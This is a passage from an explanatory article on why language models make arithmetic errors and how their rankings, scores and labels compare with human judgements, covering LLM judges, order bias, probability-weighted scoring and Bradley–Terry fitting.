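Such an error does no harm when the true value is 1.51, but when it is 0.98 or 1.02, the estimate falls on the wrong side of 1 about a third of the time. The model does make mistakes most often near whole numbers and least often about halfway between them. The value that determines the carry into the thousands column is 0.999 for 555 + 444 and 1.000 for 555 + 445, a difference too small to detect with an error of 0.05. That error was measured on the sums in the test, so a model may well do better on short ones.

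Wen and colleagues also pushed the network's activity in the direction that represents a larger carry. This switched the output from 4 to 5, and a smaller push was enough when the carry was already near a threshold.

When the model wrote a wrong digit, the correct one was often still present in the network. Wen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the column total and the carry from the last layer, and replaced the model's digit when it was inconsistent with these readings. This corrected 30% of the wrong digits and made about 2% of the right ones wrong, raising accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a related test, they rebuilt each digit from the two readings. Accuracy was 96.0% when they replaced the carry reading with the true carry, but only 90.5% when they replaced the column total reading with the true total, so most of the errors came from the carry.

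Frontier models may go wrong in the same way. Their errors fit this account, because a column that adds up to 9 or 10 puts the carry near a threshold, where Bie and colleagues found most of the carry errors. But this is an inference from wrong answers. The interpretability studies looked mainly at models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The largest open model was Llama 3 70B, and the only commercial one was Claude 3.5 Haiku. Wen and colleagues expect models with multi-digit tokens to work similarly, but haven't shown it.

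Bie and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can in principle add exactly. Training does not seem to lead these networks to a reliable method.

### Why multiplication is harder

Multiplication shows more clearly how training can fail to find a method that a network is able to carry out. The middle digits of a product depend on many digits of the numbers being multiplied. In 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, the thousands column contains four single-digit products (1 × 5, 3 × 0, 3 × 1 and 8 × 5), which add up to 48. A carry of 1 from the hundreds makes 49, so the thousands digit is 9 and 4 is carried to the next column. The carry from the hundreds depends in turn on the six products in the lower columns, whereas the last digit of the answer depends only on 1 × 5.

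Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. They had it write the lowest digit first, so the order of writing was no obstacle. It still got fewer than 1% of the products right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. It first learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the third lowest, but never the four in between. A version with 12 layers did no better.

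Larger models show the same weakness. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after they were trained to multiply numbers with three to five digits. Accuracy was above 95% for the first and last digits of the answer but fell to about 10% in the middle, no better than random guessing.

Bai and colleagues then trained the same small network by a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, each training example includes the working, which for 12 × 34 is the partial products 48 and 360 and the running sum 408. With each pass through the data, the training program removes a few more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remain. The network then has to do the working internally. After 13 passes, it got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps.

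The successful network learned to store intermediate results. Its first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieves the information required for the current digit. The network trained in the ordinary way showed no sign of using all the relevant digits.

To check this diagnosis, Bai and colleagues went back to ordinary training but also had the network predict, for each digit of the answer, the column total including the carry, such as the 49 above. With this extra signal the two-layer network reached 99%, which is good evidence that it had lacked guidance and not capacity. The method is limited as a general remedy because somebody has to know in advance which intermediate values matter, and Bai and colleagues say their signal is specific to multiplication.

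The failures are also easy to overinterpret. Bai and colleagues mention that a two-billion-parameter model reached 95% accuracy after ordinary training in earlier work by Yang and colleagues (2023), so size does seem to help at some point. *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a University of Chicago news article about the work by Bai and colleagues, states that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication. That is no longer true of models with room to reason, the best of which now multiply twenty-digit numbers.

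Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes Bai and colleagues' claim that the difficulty comes from the distance between digits that affect each other. Wei argues that this distance results from writing the numbers in a line and expecting an answer after a fixed number of steps. In school multiplication, after all, each step involves only a couple of digits and a carry.

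To multiply two binary numbers, Wei arranged the products of all pairs of their digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. The network repeats this update until the grid stops changing. It trained on numbers of at most six binary digits but made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 digits. Transformers given the same grid learned the single update perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it.

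This shows that multiplication consists of simple local steps. But the grid supplies all the digit products at the start, and the number of updates grows with the length of the numbers. A language model that answers immediately has neither advantage. Bai and colleagues' remedy was to change the training so that the network learned to keep intermediate results, whereas Wei's network relies on a better layout and more steps.

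### What written-out steps and code change

Written-out reasoning gives a model more computing steps and a place to keep intermediate results. A transformer has a fixed number of layers (28 in GPT-J) and runs through them once per token, however hard the problem. If it has to answer immediately, it must compute the first digits in a single run. Each token of working adds another run, which Wei describes as restoring computing steps that the fixed depth had taken away. Later steps can also read partial results from the text, so the network doesn't have to learn to store them internally.

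The model can also write the digits separately, which makes the columns easier to line up. It can then start from the right and do a series of easy sums, such as 7 + 5 + 1, instead of guessing the result of a whole chain of carries at once.

Errors can still accumulate. If a model gets 99.99% of its column steps right and never checks them, it will get about 99% of 100-digit sums right but only about 90% of 1,000-digit sums. This estimate just applies the formula for close carries to written steps. A model that reviews its work may do better, but the estimate shows how reliable each step has to be. Mohsenvand's Sketchpad suggests that even a very small model can be this reliable if an ordinary program keeps track of the columns.

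With code, an interpreter carries out the steps outside the network and applies the same carry rule to numbers of any length. The model still copies the result one token at a time, which probably explains the copying errors that Bie and colleagues saw.

### Why a rough answer is easier

A model that answers at once often gets the size of a number right even when it gets the digits wrong. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) showed this with three models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and 13B and Mistral-7B. For 592 × 392, which is 232,064, both Llama models confidently gave 2 as the first digit but got the last digit, 4, right in only about 20% of tries. The last digit should be the easy one, because it needs only 2 × 2.

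The same thing happened with other numbers. For products of two five-digit numbers, Llama 2 13B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit only 0.13. For Mistral-7B the figures were 0.99 and 0.22. Each figure is an average over just ten problems, but the gap is large.

Gambardella and colleagues think the models probably round, but they didn't look inside the networks to confirm this. Rounding to 600 × 400 gives 240,000, which has the right first digit and is only 3% too high. Rounding can't be the whole explanation, though, because it can give the wrong first digit when the product is near a power of ten. For example, 316 × 316 is 99,856 and 317 × 317 is 100,489, but both round to 300 × 300.

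The models got the last digit wrong partly because they lost track of their position in the answer. On 592 × 392, the Llama models most often stopped after five digits instead of six. When the researchers supplied all the earlier digits, the probability of the correct last digit on the five-digit problems rose from 0.13 to 0.43 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.22 to 0.55 for Mistral-7B, even though the last digit doesn't depend on the earlier ones. Training can largely remove this weakness. The trained Gemma and Llama models got the last digit right but failed on the middle digits.

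The first digit is easier to get right because small errors rarely change it. If a network's internal estimate of 232,064 is off by 1%, the error is about 2,300. An error of that size usually leaves the first two digits correct but almost certainly makes the last four wrong. Consistent with this, when the small models that Bolton and colleagues tested got a product wrong, their answer was often close to the right one. An estimate needs only the first one or two digits to be right, and a comparison works if the errors are smaller than the gap between the two items.

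## How well models rank and describe

Language models rank and label things well on many tasks, but not all. In recent tests, the rank correlation between their order and a reference order ranges from about 0.9 when ranking political advertisements by negativity to under 0.5 when ranking exam questions by difficulty. The reference order is usually based on human judgement and only sometimes on real-world outcomes.

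### Why an order can be right when the numbers are wrong

A ranking depends only on which of two numbers is larger, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it. This is how the repair estimates described earlier could be far off in dollars and still have a perfect rank correlation.

A comparison also cancels any error that both items share. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models grade how relevant passages were to search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3. The error was largely shared, since the models graded 45% to 67% of the passages higher than human assessors had and only 5% to 12% lower. When the same models chose the more relevant of two passages, their choice changed with the order of the passages in 24% to 45% of pairs, which left no usable answer. In the remaining pairs, they agreed with the human grades 85% to 93% of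 the time.

Errors specific to one item don't cancel. A simple model of them goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published a law of comparative judgement in 1927. Suppose the language model's impression of each item is the true value plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the true values differ by *d*, the difference between the two impressions averages *d* and has a standard deviation of σ√2, because the variances add. The model orders the items correctly whenever that difference has the right sign, which happens with probability

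Φ(*d* / (σ√2)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. With σ = 1 and a true gap of 2, the chance is about 92%. It drops to 76% for a gap of 1 and 64% for a gap of 0.5, and approaches 50% as the gap closes. A model can therefore be very good at telling excellent work from poor work and little better than a coin at ranking the top two candidates.

The formula gives no reason to ask for comparisons rather than scores, because sorting two scores also compares them. Asking for a comparison helps if the model's errors become smaller, or more alike, when it sees both items together. It also helps if the written score loses information, as when impressions of 6.6 and 7.3 are both written as 7.

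Repeating comparisons averages out random errors but not systematic ones, such as the tendency to mark down short passages, which Yu and colleagues observed. Some comparisons also remain hard for strong models, such as judging which of two research proposals is better.

### Scores that bunch on a few numbers

The most thorough comparison of these methods is by Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. They used three collections of American political text:

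- 334 survey answers, ordered by how much fear of immigration they express
- 935 advertisements from the 2008 Senate elections, ordered by how negative they are
- 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, ordered by how far the speaker was grandstanding and not seeking facts

For each collection, online workers had compared thousands of pairs of texts, and a Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into a reference score for every text. A language model does well in this study if it agrees with those workers.

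Five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters first scored each text from 1 to 9. The scores bunched on a few values. For example, Llama 3.3 70B gave most advertisements a 1 or an 8. Different models favoured different values, so they agreed only moderately at best, even within one model family. A researcher who treated the scores as measurements could reach different conclusions by switching models.

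On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. Licht and colleagues suspect that this bunching comes from training, partly because some numbers are much more common in text than others. In one large training collection, "25 percent" appears about five million times, and "24 percent" and "26 percent" about one million times each.

Newer models bunch their scores too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. It gave only two different marks, 3.5 and 7.5, in the 15 cases that several graders marked. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so its descriptions were much finer-grained than its marks.

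The choice of scale also affects the scores a model gives. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the range of numbers a model could use to grade answers to benchmark questions, then converted the results to a common scale. Shifting the range lowered the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, by 7.5 points. Scores on tasks with checkable answers changed less.

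### Reading the score from the probabilities

The score a model writes is normally the most probable number. Suppose a model gives one text a 0.5 probability of scoring 6, 0.3 of 7 and 0.2 of 8, and another text 0.5 of 6, 0.4 of 5 and 0.1 of 4. It writes 6 both times, although the probability-weighted average is 6.7 for the first text and 5.4 for the second. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that picking the most probable score can map two different assessments to the same number, while an average keeps them apart.

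Probability-weighted scoring uses that average. With *P*(*k*) as the probability of the token for score *k*, the score is

Σ *k* · *P*(*k*) / Σ *P*(*k*),

summed over the numbers on the scale. The two texts above get 6.7 and 5.4.

Licht and colleagues found that comparisons gave better measurements than plain written scores, but that probability-weighted scores did at least as well as comparisons. The table shows rank correlations with the readers' order. The first two rows are for Qwen 2.5 72B with five worked examples in the prompt. The other rows are for DeBERTa, a model about a hundredth of the size, which was fine-tuned (trained further) for this one task.

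| Method | Fear of immigration | Negative advertisements | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Probability-weighted scores | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning on 2,000 human-labelled pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuning on all training pairs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Written scores are weak partly because of how people extract them from the model. The model's probabilities contain a finer judgement than the single digit it writes. Comparisons are one way to recover that judgement. Probability-weighted scores are another, and they need only one request per text instead of one or more per pair.

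Comparisons were most useful as training data. Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa to give a higher score to the text the readers had chosen from each pair. It could then score new texts one at a time. When trained directly on numerical scores, it needed more data to perform equally well. On grandstanding, 500 pairs were enough to match the best prompted model's rank correlation.

A model can rank texts well and still get the distances between them wrong. On the advertisements, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B had similar rank correlations (0.90 and 0.92), but Llama's typical error was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.17 for Qwen. Llama put nearly all its probability on one number, so averaging by probability hardly changed its bunched scores. Qwen's comparisons ordered the texts less well than its weighted scores on the survey answers and on grandstanding, but gave smaller errors (0.16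 against 0.20 and 0.19 against 0.29). This may be partly because the reference scores also came from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives more direct evidence that the written score leaves out information. In the paper, models graded pairs of chatbot responses for which the better response was already known, mostly from human preferences. Across models, question types and ways of asking, the probability-weighted average of the possible scores did better than the most probable score in 92 of 120 cases. GPT-4o gave both responses the same written score in 17% of pairs, and on those tied pairs the averages favoured the better response 72% of the time. GPT-4o still tied on 20% of pairs when the scale had 99 points instead of 9.

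In that study, GPT-4o did better with comparisons than with weighted scores (90.5% against 88.0% on the larger benchmark), while smaller models often did better with single scores. Wang and colleagues think a model has to be fairly strong to benefit from seeing both items at once.

Weighted scoring is hard to use with many commercial models because they hide their token probabilities or reveal only some of them. When Licht and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-4o, the interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens, and for more than 90% of texts at least one of the nine possible scores was missing. Written-out reasoning also narrows the spread of probability across the scores, because the model has usually settled on one number by the time it answers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's spread fell by more than half. The method therefore works better with open models that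 answer immediately than with the reasoning models that most people now use.

Weighting a model's ratings by their probabilities may still leave the scores bunched. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate European companies' reports on their emission targets from 1 to 5. Most ratings were still close to whole numbers after weighting, whereas scores from comparisons were spread out. The researchers checked both against the "A List" of leading companies compiled by CDP, an organisation that collects such reports. At the best cut-off, the share of A-List companies scoring above it exceeded the share of other companies by 46 percentage points for the best ratings and 45 for the best comparisons, so the spread-out scores were no better at picking out the leaders. Neither method could be expected to separate the groups cleanly, because the A List is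 an outside assessment based on dozens of questions and the model read the answers to only two.

Human readers disagree too, which limits how well any model can score. For the advertisements, experts' direct ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the online workers' order, lower than Qwen's. Licht and colleagues had four people judge 60 pairs of survey answers on which Qwen and the workers' scores disagreed sharply, without knowing which choice was Qwen's. The majority agreed with Qwen on 41 pairs and with the workers' scores on one, and reached no decision on the other 18. Two of the four judges had co-written the study, and the pairs were extreme cases, but some of Qwen's apparent errors were evidently errors in the workers' scores.

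### Predicting which exam questions are hard

Agreement with readers is a natural way to check a model's rating of how negative an advertisement sounds, but its rating of an exam question's difficulty can be checked against real candidates' results. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, used 667 retired questions from the USMLE, the licensing exam for American doctors, and 528 from the PANCE, the exam for physician assistants.

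Six open models rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100. They also compared questions two at a time, with each pair shown in both orders and at least 40 comparisons per question. A Bradley–Terry model turned the results into scores. Comparisons gave a higher rank correlation with actual difficulty than ratings did in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and exam. For the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, the correlation rose from .349 to .424 on the USMLE and from .411 to .439 on the PANCE. Some of the gain may come from the prompts' wording, because the comparison prompt cast the model as an exam candidate and the rating prompt cast it as an experienced question writer.

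Gemma 4 was right in about 64% of single comparisons, counting a contradictory pair of answers as half right. Under the noise model, that is the accuracy expected when the true gap is half a standard deviation of the error. Its accuracy exceeded 80% for the pairs furthest apart in difficulty, as the noise model predicts.

The noise model leaves out systematic errors, which averaging can't remove. Most of the errors made by the weakest judge, Gemma 3 27B, were of this kind. It gave the same answer in both orders for more than 80% of pairs, but was right only 53% to 56% of the time. Going from 5 to 40 comparisons per question raised its correlation on the USMLE only from .158 to .174.

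Xiong and colleagues then combined comparisons and ratings with other signals. They had models answer the questions and recorded, for example, how much probability each model gave to the right option. They also added simple features such as question length and fitted a statistical model to part of the data. On the remaining questions, the best combinations reached rank correlations of .447 for the USMLE and .494 for the PANCE. Comparisons were the most consistent single signal, reaching .425 and .450 with only the simple features added. The further gains from combining more signals were too small to distinguish from chance.

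Claude Opus 5, a commercial model, reached .443 and .488 with one direct rating per question. The differences from the combined systems are much smaller than their uncertainty of about ±0.1. An exam board that can't send unreleased questions to an outside company can therefore do about as well with open models on its own computers. But the result isn't evidence that comparisons are better than ratings in general, since a stronger model matched the combined systems with direct ratings alone. Xiong and colleagues didn't test Claude on comparisons.

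All of these correlations are modest. If difficulty and predictions both follow roughly normal distributions, a system with a rank correlation between .45 and .49 puts about two out of three random pairs of questions in the right order, compared with one in two for guessing. The systems are worse at predicting the difficulty values themselves. On the USMLE, always guessing the average difficulty gives a typical error of 0.311, and the best-ranking system reduced that only to 0.280. The rankings have still improved, since the winner of a 2024 competition on the same questions had a rank correlation of .25. Xiong and colleagues suggest using such predictions to flag questions for review or to supplement scarce data from candidates, but don't think they can replace trials with real people.

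The contrast with the advertisements probably arises because a model can read an advertisement's negativity from its words, but to judge a question's difficulty it has to infer what thousands of candidates know and which wrong option tempts them.

### Sorting text into categories

Many research projects need labels more than rankings, for example whether a speech in parliament is about taxes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) uses one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per question. Thirteen models and the three authors, all doctoral students, labeled the texts by following the same written instructions.

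The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the seven questions where people agreed most, the students averaged 0.61 with each other, and all models but the oldest averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. On the other seven, the students averaged 0.28 with each other, and those same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with the students. Models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 therefore agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. Paid online workers agreed with the students less.

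Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. On the seven more reliable questions, the models matched the third student about 89% of the time when the other two agreed about a text, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. The researchers then rewrote one set of instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were more complicated.

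These results support using models for careful description, but the students' agreement is a lenient standard. The students had no training for the task and didn't discuss hard cases, so a trained team would probably agree more. On one question, about emotive rhetoric, they agreed no better than chance, so matching them there means little. A misreading that people and models share also wouldn't show up as disagreement.

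Agreement figures can be much higher with a different reference. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026), the best low-cost models reached 97% to 99% agreement when sorting posts about academic research into five categories, such as praise, critique and sarcasm. But two AI models wrote the posts, and Haman kept only those on which three strong models agreed, then checked the labels personally. This selection left out most of the borderline cases on which people disagree. Even so, one weak model, Llama 3.2 3B, agreed with the reference on only 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts.

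### Judging search results

Search engineers were among the first to use language models for comparisons. In *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) argued that scoring passages one at a time demands more than ranking needs, because the scores must be comparable across passages and a ranking requires only relative order. They tested this on standard collections of queries for which human assessors had graded the passages.

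Flan-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, was first asked whether each passage answered the query. Sorting the passages by the probability of "yes" or "no" scored 64.6 on the 2019 queries and 65.4 on the 2020 ones, on a measure out of 100 that rewards putting the most relevant passages near the top. Comparing all pairs of passages raised the scores to 72.4 and 70.7. GPT-4, estimated to be 50 times larger, scored 75.6 and 70.6 when it ranked whole lists.

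The single-passage method already used token probabilities, so comparisons beat probability-based scoring here, contrary to what Licht and colleagues later found. The two studies used different models and tasks, and a yes-or-no question may draw out less detail than a nine-point scale. Neither method is reliably better, so it makes sense to try both on a sample of the actual task.

The choice of method also depends on what the judgements are for, as Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) showed in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*. They had GPT-4o judge passages by several methods and checked how often each method ordered two passages as the human grades did. When the best passages were paired with irrelevant ones, comparisons matched the human order in 91% of pairs and grades from 0 to 3 matched it in 79%. When the best passages were paired with merely acceptable ones, comparisons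 matched in 71% of pairs, while yes-or-no labels gave both passages the same label in 77%.

Engineers often want such judgements to find out which of several search systems works best, but the advantage disappeared when the judgements were used this way. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of systems matched the ranking from human grades in three years of a search competition. It uses Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of systems the two rankings put in the same order.

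| GPT-4o's method | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| Grades from 0 to 3 | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Comparisons | 0.911 | 0.852 | 0.816 |

Crude labels can rank retrieval systems well because each system's score is an average over many queries and passages. Random errors largely cancel in the average, and a general leniency raises every system's score, so it need not change their order. Random errors cancel less on a single query. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a large earlier comparison in which model labels ranked systems much as human labels did overall, but less so on individual topics.

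A good ranking of systems is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are right. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) describes a test that kept a small set of human judgements and marked every other document as irrelevant without reading it. The resulting labels agreed with the human ones less than chance would (an alpha of −0.34), but on two common measures, the rankings of search systems they produced still had a correlation of 0.70 with the rankings from human labels.

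## Turning comparisons into numbers a solver can use

A model's comparisons are statements such as "the roof is more urgent than the drain", but most solvers need a number for each item. The usual conversion has six steps: define one quality, choose the pairs, ask about each pair in both orders, average the answers, fit a score to each item, and check the fit. The fitted scores summarize the comparisons well, but a solver can't always validly add them up.

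### Defining the quality and choosing the pairs

If the model is only asked which repair is better, it may weigh urgency in one pair and popularity in the next. The prompt should name and define a single quality, and leave out anything the solver handles. For example, cost counts twice if the model marks down expensive repairs and the solver also has a budget limit.

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open models compare arguments on one quality at a time: logic, persuasiveness, or usefulness in resolving a disagreement. Even with definitions, scores from the best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, correlated only moderately with scores from human comparisons (0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure). The human scores are noisy, though, because only one person judged each pair.

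A set of *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 items and 499,500 for 1,000. Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of requests. A sparse design uses only some of the pairs. It works because comparisons also give indirect evidence, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A is probably ahead of C. The chosen pairs must still link all the items, because two groups with no comparisons between them can't be placed relative to each other. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, check that all the items are linked before fitting, using a simple search through the network of comparisons.

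*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse design on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. In each of 40 rounds, a program paired the papers at random and GPT-5-mini picked the better one in each pair. The 20,000 comparisons covered about 4% of possible pairs and cost about $120. After 5 rounds, a randomly chosen accepted paper ranked above a randomly chosen rejected one 65% of the time. This rose to 69% after 10 rounds, 70% after 20 and 71% after 40, so the second half of the spending added only one percentage point.

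The ranking was still coarse. Epstein and colleagues wanted to find borderline papers that deserved an extra reviewer. The ranking marked 30% of the papers as borderline. Of these, 41% were borderline according to the human reviews and decisions, compared with 30% of a random selection.

### Asking in both orders

Researchers call a model that makes such comparisons a judge. Many judges favour an item because of its position in the prompt. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, showing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times, and therefore different summaries, in 24% to 53% of pairs.

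The direction of the bias depended on the prompt's layout. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when the article came after. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A correction worked out for one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

The size of the bias also varies between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second item in both orders 794 times and the first item in both orders once. The counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 68 and 38. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure can make a judge look better than it is, because errors in opposite directions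 cancel. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight judges compared chatbot answers that contained advertising, swapping the order of the answers led to inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average and 24% for the most consistent judge.

Rankings can still be accurate despite these rates, because most of the contradictions involve items of similar quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small models as judges on 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by readability and on 200 graded student essays. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest pairs and 96% of those furthest apart. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, but their rankings were almost equally accurate, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 with the teachers' ranking.

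Across judges and text collections, consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy. Consistency on all pairs correlated at only 0.56, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 12 data points. Contradictions on clearly unequal pairs are therefore more useful for choosing a judge. Close pairs matter more when the budget cutoff falls between two similar items.

The standard correction is to average the two orders. If the judge picks A with probability *p*(A, B) when A comes first, and picks B with probability *p*(B, A) when B comes first, the corrected probability that A wins is

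½ [*p*(A, B) + 1 − *p*(B, A)].

With plain verdicts, an item that wins in both orders gets a win, and a contradiction counts as half a win for each.

Averaging over both presentation orders restores the ranking but shrinks the gap. Suppose a judge without order bias would pick A over B 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. If being shown first adds 2 to an item's log-odds, the judge picks A 95% of the time when A comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. The average is 61%, so A still leads, but by less. *BayesJudge* instead estimates the position effect as a separate term in the statistical model, which can avoid the shrinkage if the effect is constant.

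### Ties and circular preferences

Contradictions also become rarer when the judge may call two items equal. Zarei and colleagues allowed ties and prompted the judge to reflect on each criterion before deciding, which together reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Part of such a reduction can come from pairs that the judge now calls equal in both orders, and these pairs add little to the ranking.

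A tie usually counts as half a win for each item. Xu and colleagues counted ties this way, and their rankings hardly changed when they left the ties out. Ocampo and colleagues counted a tie as one win for each item, which gives it the weight of two comparisons. *LLMAdBench* uses Davidson's version of the Bradley–Terry model, which adds a parameter for how often ties occur.

Circular preferences, with A above B, B above C and C above A, would be a more basic problem, because no set of scores can reproduce them. They seem to be rare once order bias is removed. Zarei and colleagues found that at most 1.7% of groups of three summaries were circular when every pair had the same winner in both orders. In the worst cases, though, only 117 to 161 of 800 groups met that condition. Brocai and Becker found practically no cycles. Their judges more often tied A with B and B with C but put A above C, which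 makes sense if each difference is too small to notice alone but the combined difference is noticeable.

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports far more cycles. When small open models compared six chatbot replies for how engaging they were, there were on average 0.44 cycles per group of three replies. But if every pair has one winner, at most 8 of the 20 possible groups can be cycles, a rate of 0.40. The count therefore probably includes contradictions between the two orders.

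### Fitting the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that odds multiply along a chain: if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A beats C at 4 to 1. Take any item as a reference and let γᵢ be the odds that item *i* beats it. The odds that *i* beats *j* are then γᵢ/γⱼ, which gives the probability

P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

The number γᵢ is the item's strength. With the log-strength *s*ᵢ = ln γᵢ, the same formula becomes

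P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)),

so only differences between log-strengths matter. This is close to Thurstone's model of noisy impressions, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one.

To fit the model, a program looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If *i* beat *j* *w*ᵢⱼ times, it maximizes the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ ln P(*i* beats *j*) over all ordered pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to *s*ᵢ to zero gives

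*W*ᵢ = Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ),

where *W*ᵢ is the item's total number of wins and *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of times *i* and *j* met. The best strengths are thus the ones for which every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

Suppose a judge compares three repairs, with 30 comparisons per pair, half in each order. A beats B 20 times, A beats C 24 times and B beats C 20 times. A program can solve the equations by starting with all strengths at 1 and repeatedly replacing each γᵢ with *W*ᵢ / Σⱼ [*n*ᵢⱼ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)]. The strengths are in the ratio 2.75 : 1.88 : 1 after one round and 3.50 : 2.04 : 1 after two, and they eventually settle at 4 : 2 : 1.

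| Repair | Wins out of 60 | Average win rate | Strength | Log-strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 0.733 | 4 | 1.386 |
| B | 30 | 0.500 | 2 | 0.693 |
| C | 16 | 0.267 | 1 | 0 |

These strengths reproduce the data exactly. A should beat B in 4/6 of their 30 comparisons (20 wins), A should beat C in 4/5 of theirs (24 wins), and B should beat C in 2/3 of theirs (20 wins). Real data rarely fit this well. An item that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite strength, so programs often add a small penalty on extreme values.

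When every pair is compared equally often, the fitted strengths rank the items in the same order as their win rates. The model becomes useful for ranking when few of the possible pairs are compared, because one item may have faced only weak opponents and another only strong ones.

This casts doubt on one explanation by Qian and colleagues, who had small language models compare all pairs of news summaries. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.36 with average win probabilities to 0.45 with a fitted model. They credit the structure that the fitted model imposes, but both methods would have produced the same ranking from the same probabilities. The fit used probabilities averaged over both orders of presentation, while the plain average apparently did not, so most of the gain probably came from correcting for order bias.

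### Checking the fit

Scores can look reasonable even when the model fits badly. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 20 times out of 30. Every item then has 30 wins, so the fitted strengths are equal and the model predicts 15 wins in every pairing. The scores look like a three-way tie, although the judge had a clear preference in each pair. Detecting this requires comparing predicted and observed wins for each pair, or holding back some comparisons and testing how well the scores predict them.

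The usual margins of error assume that comparisons are independent, but 30 answers from one model are not. When Ocampo and colleagues ran each comparison three times, the verdict changed in fewer than 8% of cases, so repeating the same prompt adds little information. The money is usually better spent on different pairs, wordings or judges.

### When sorting or scoring is the better buy

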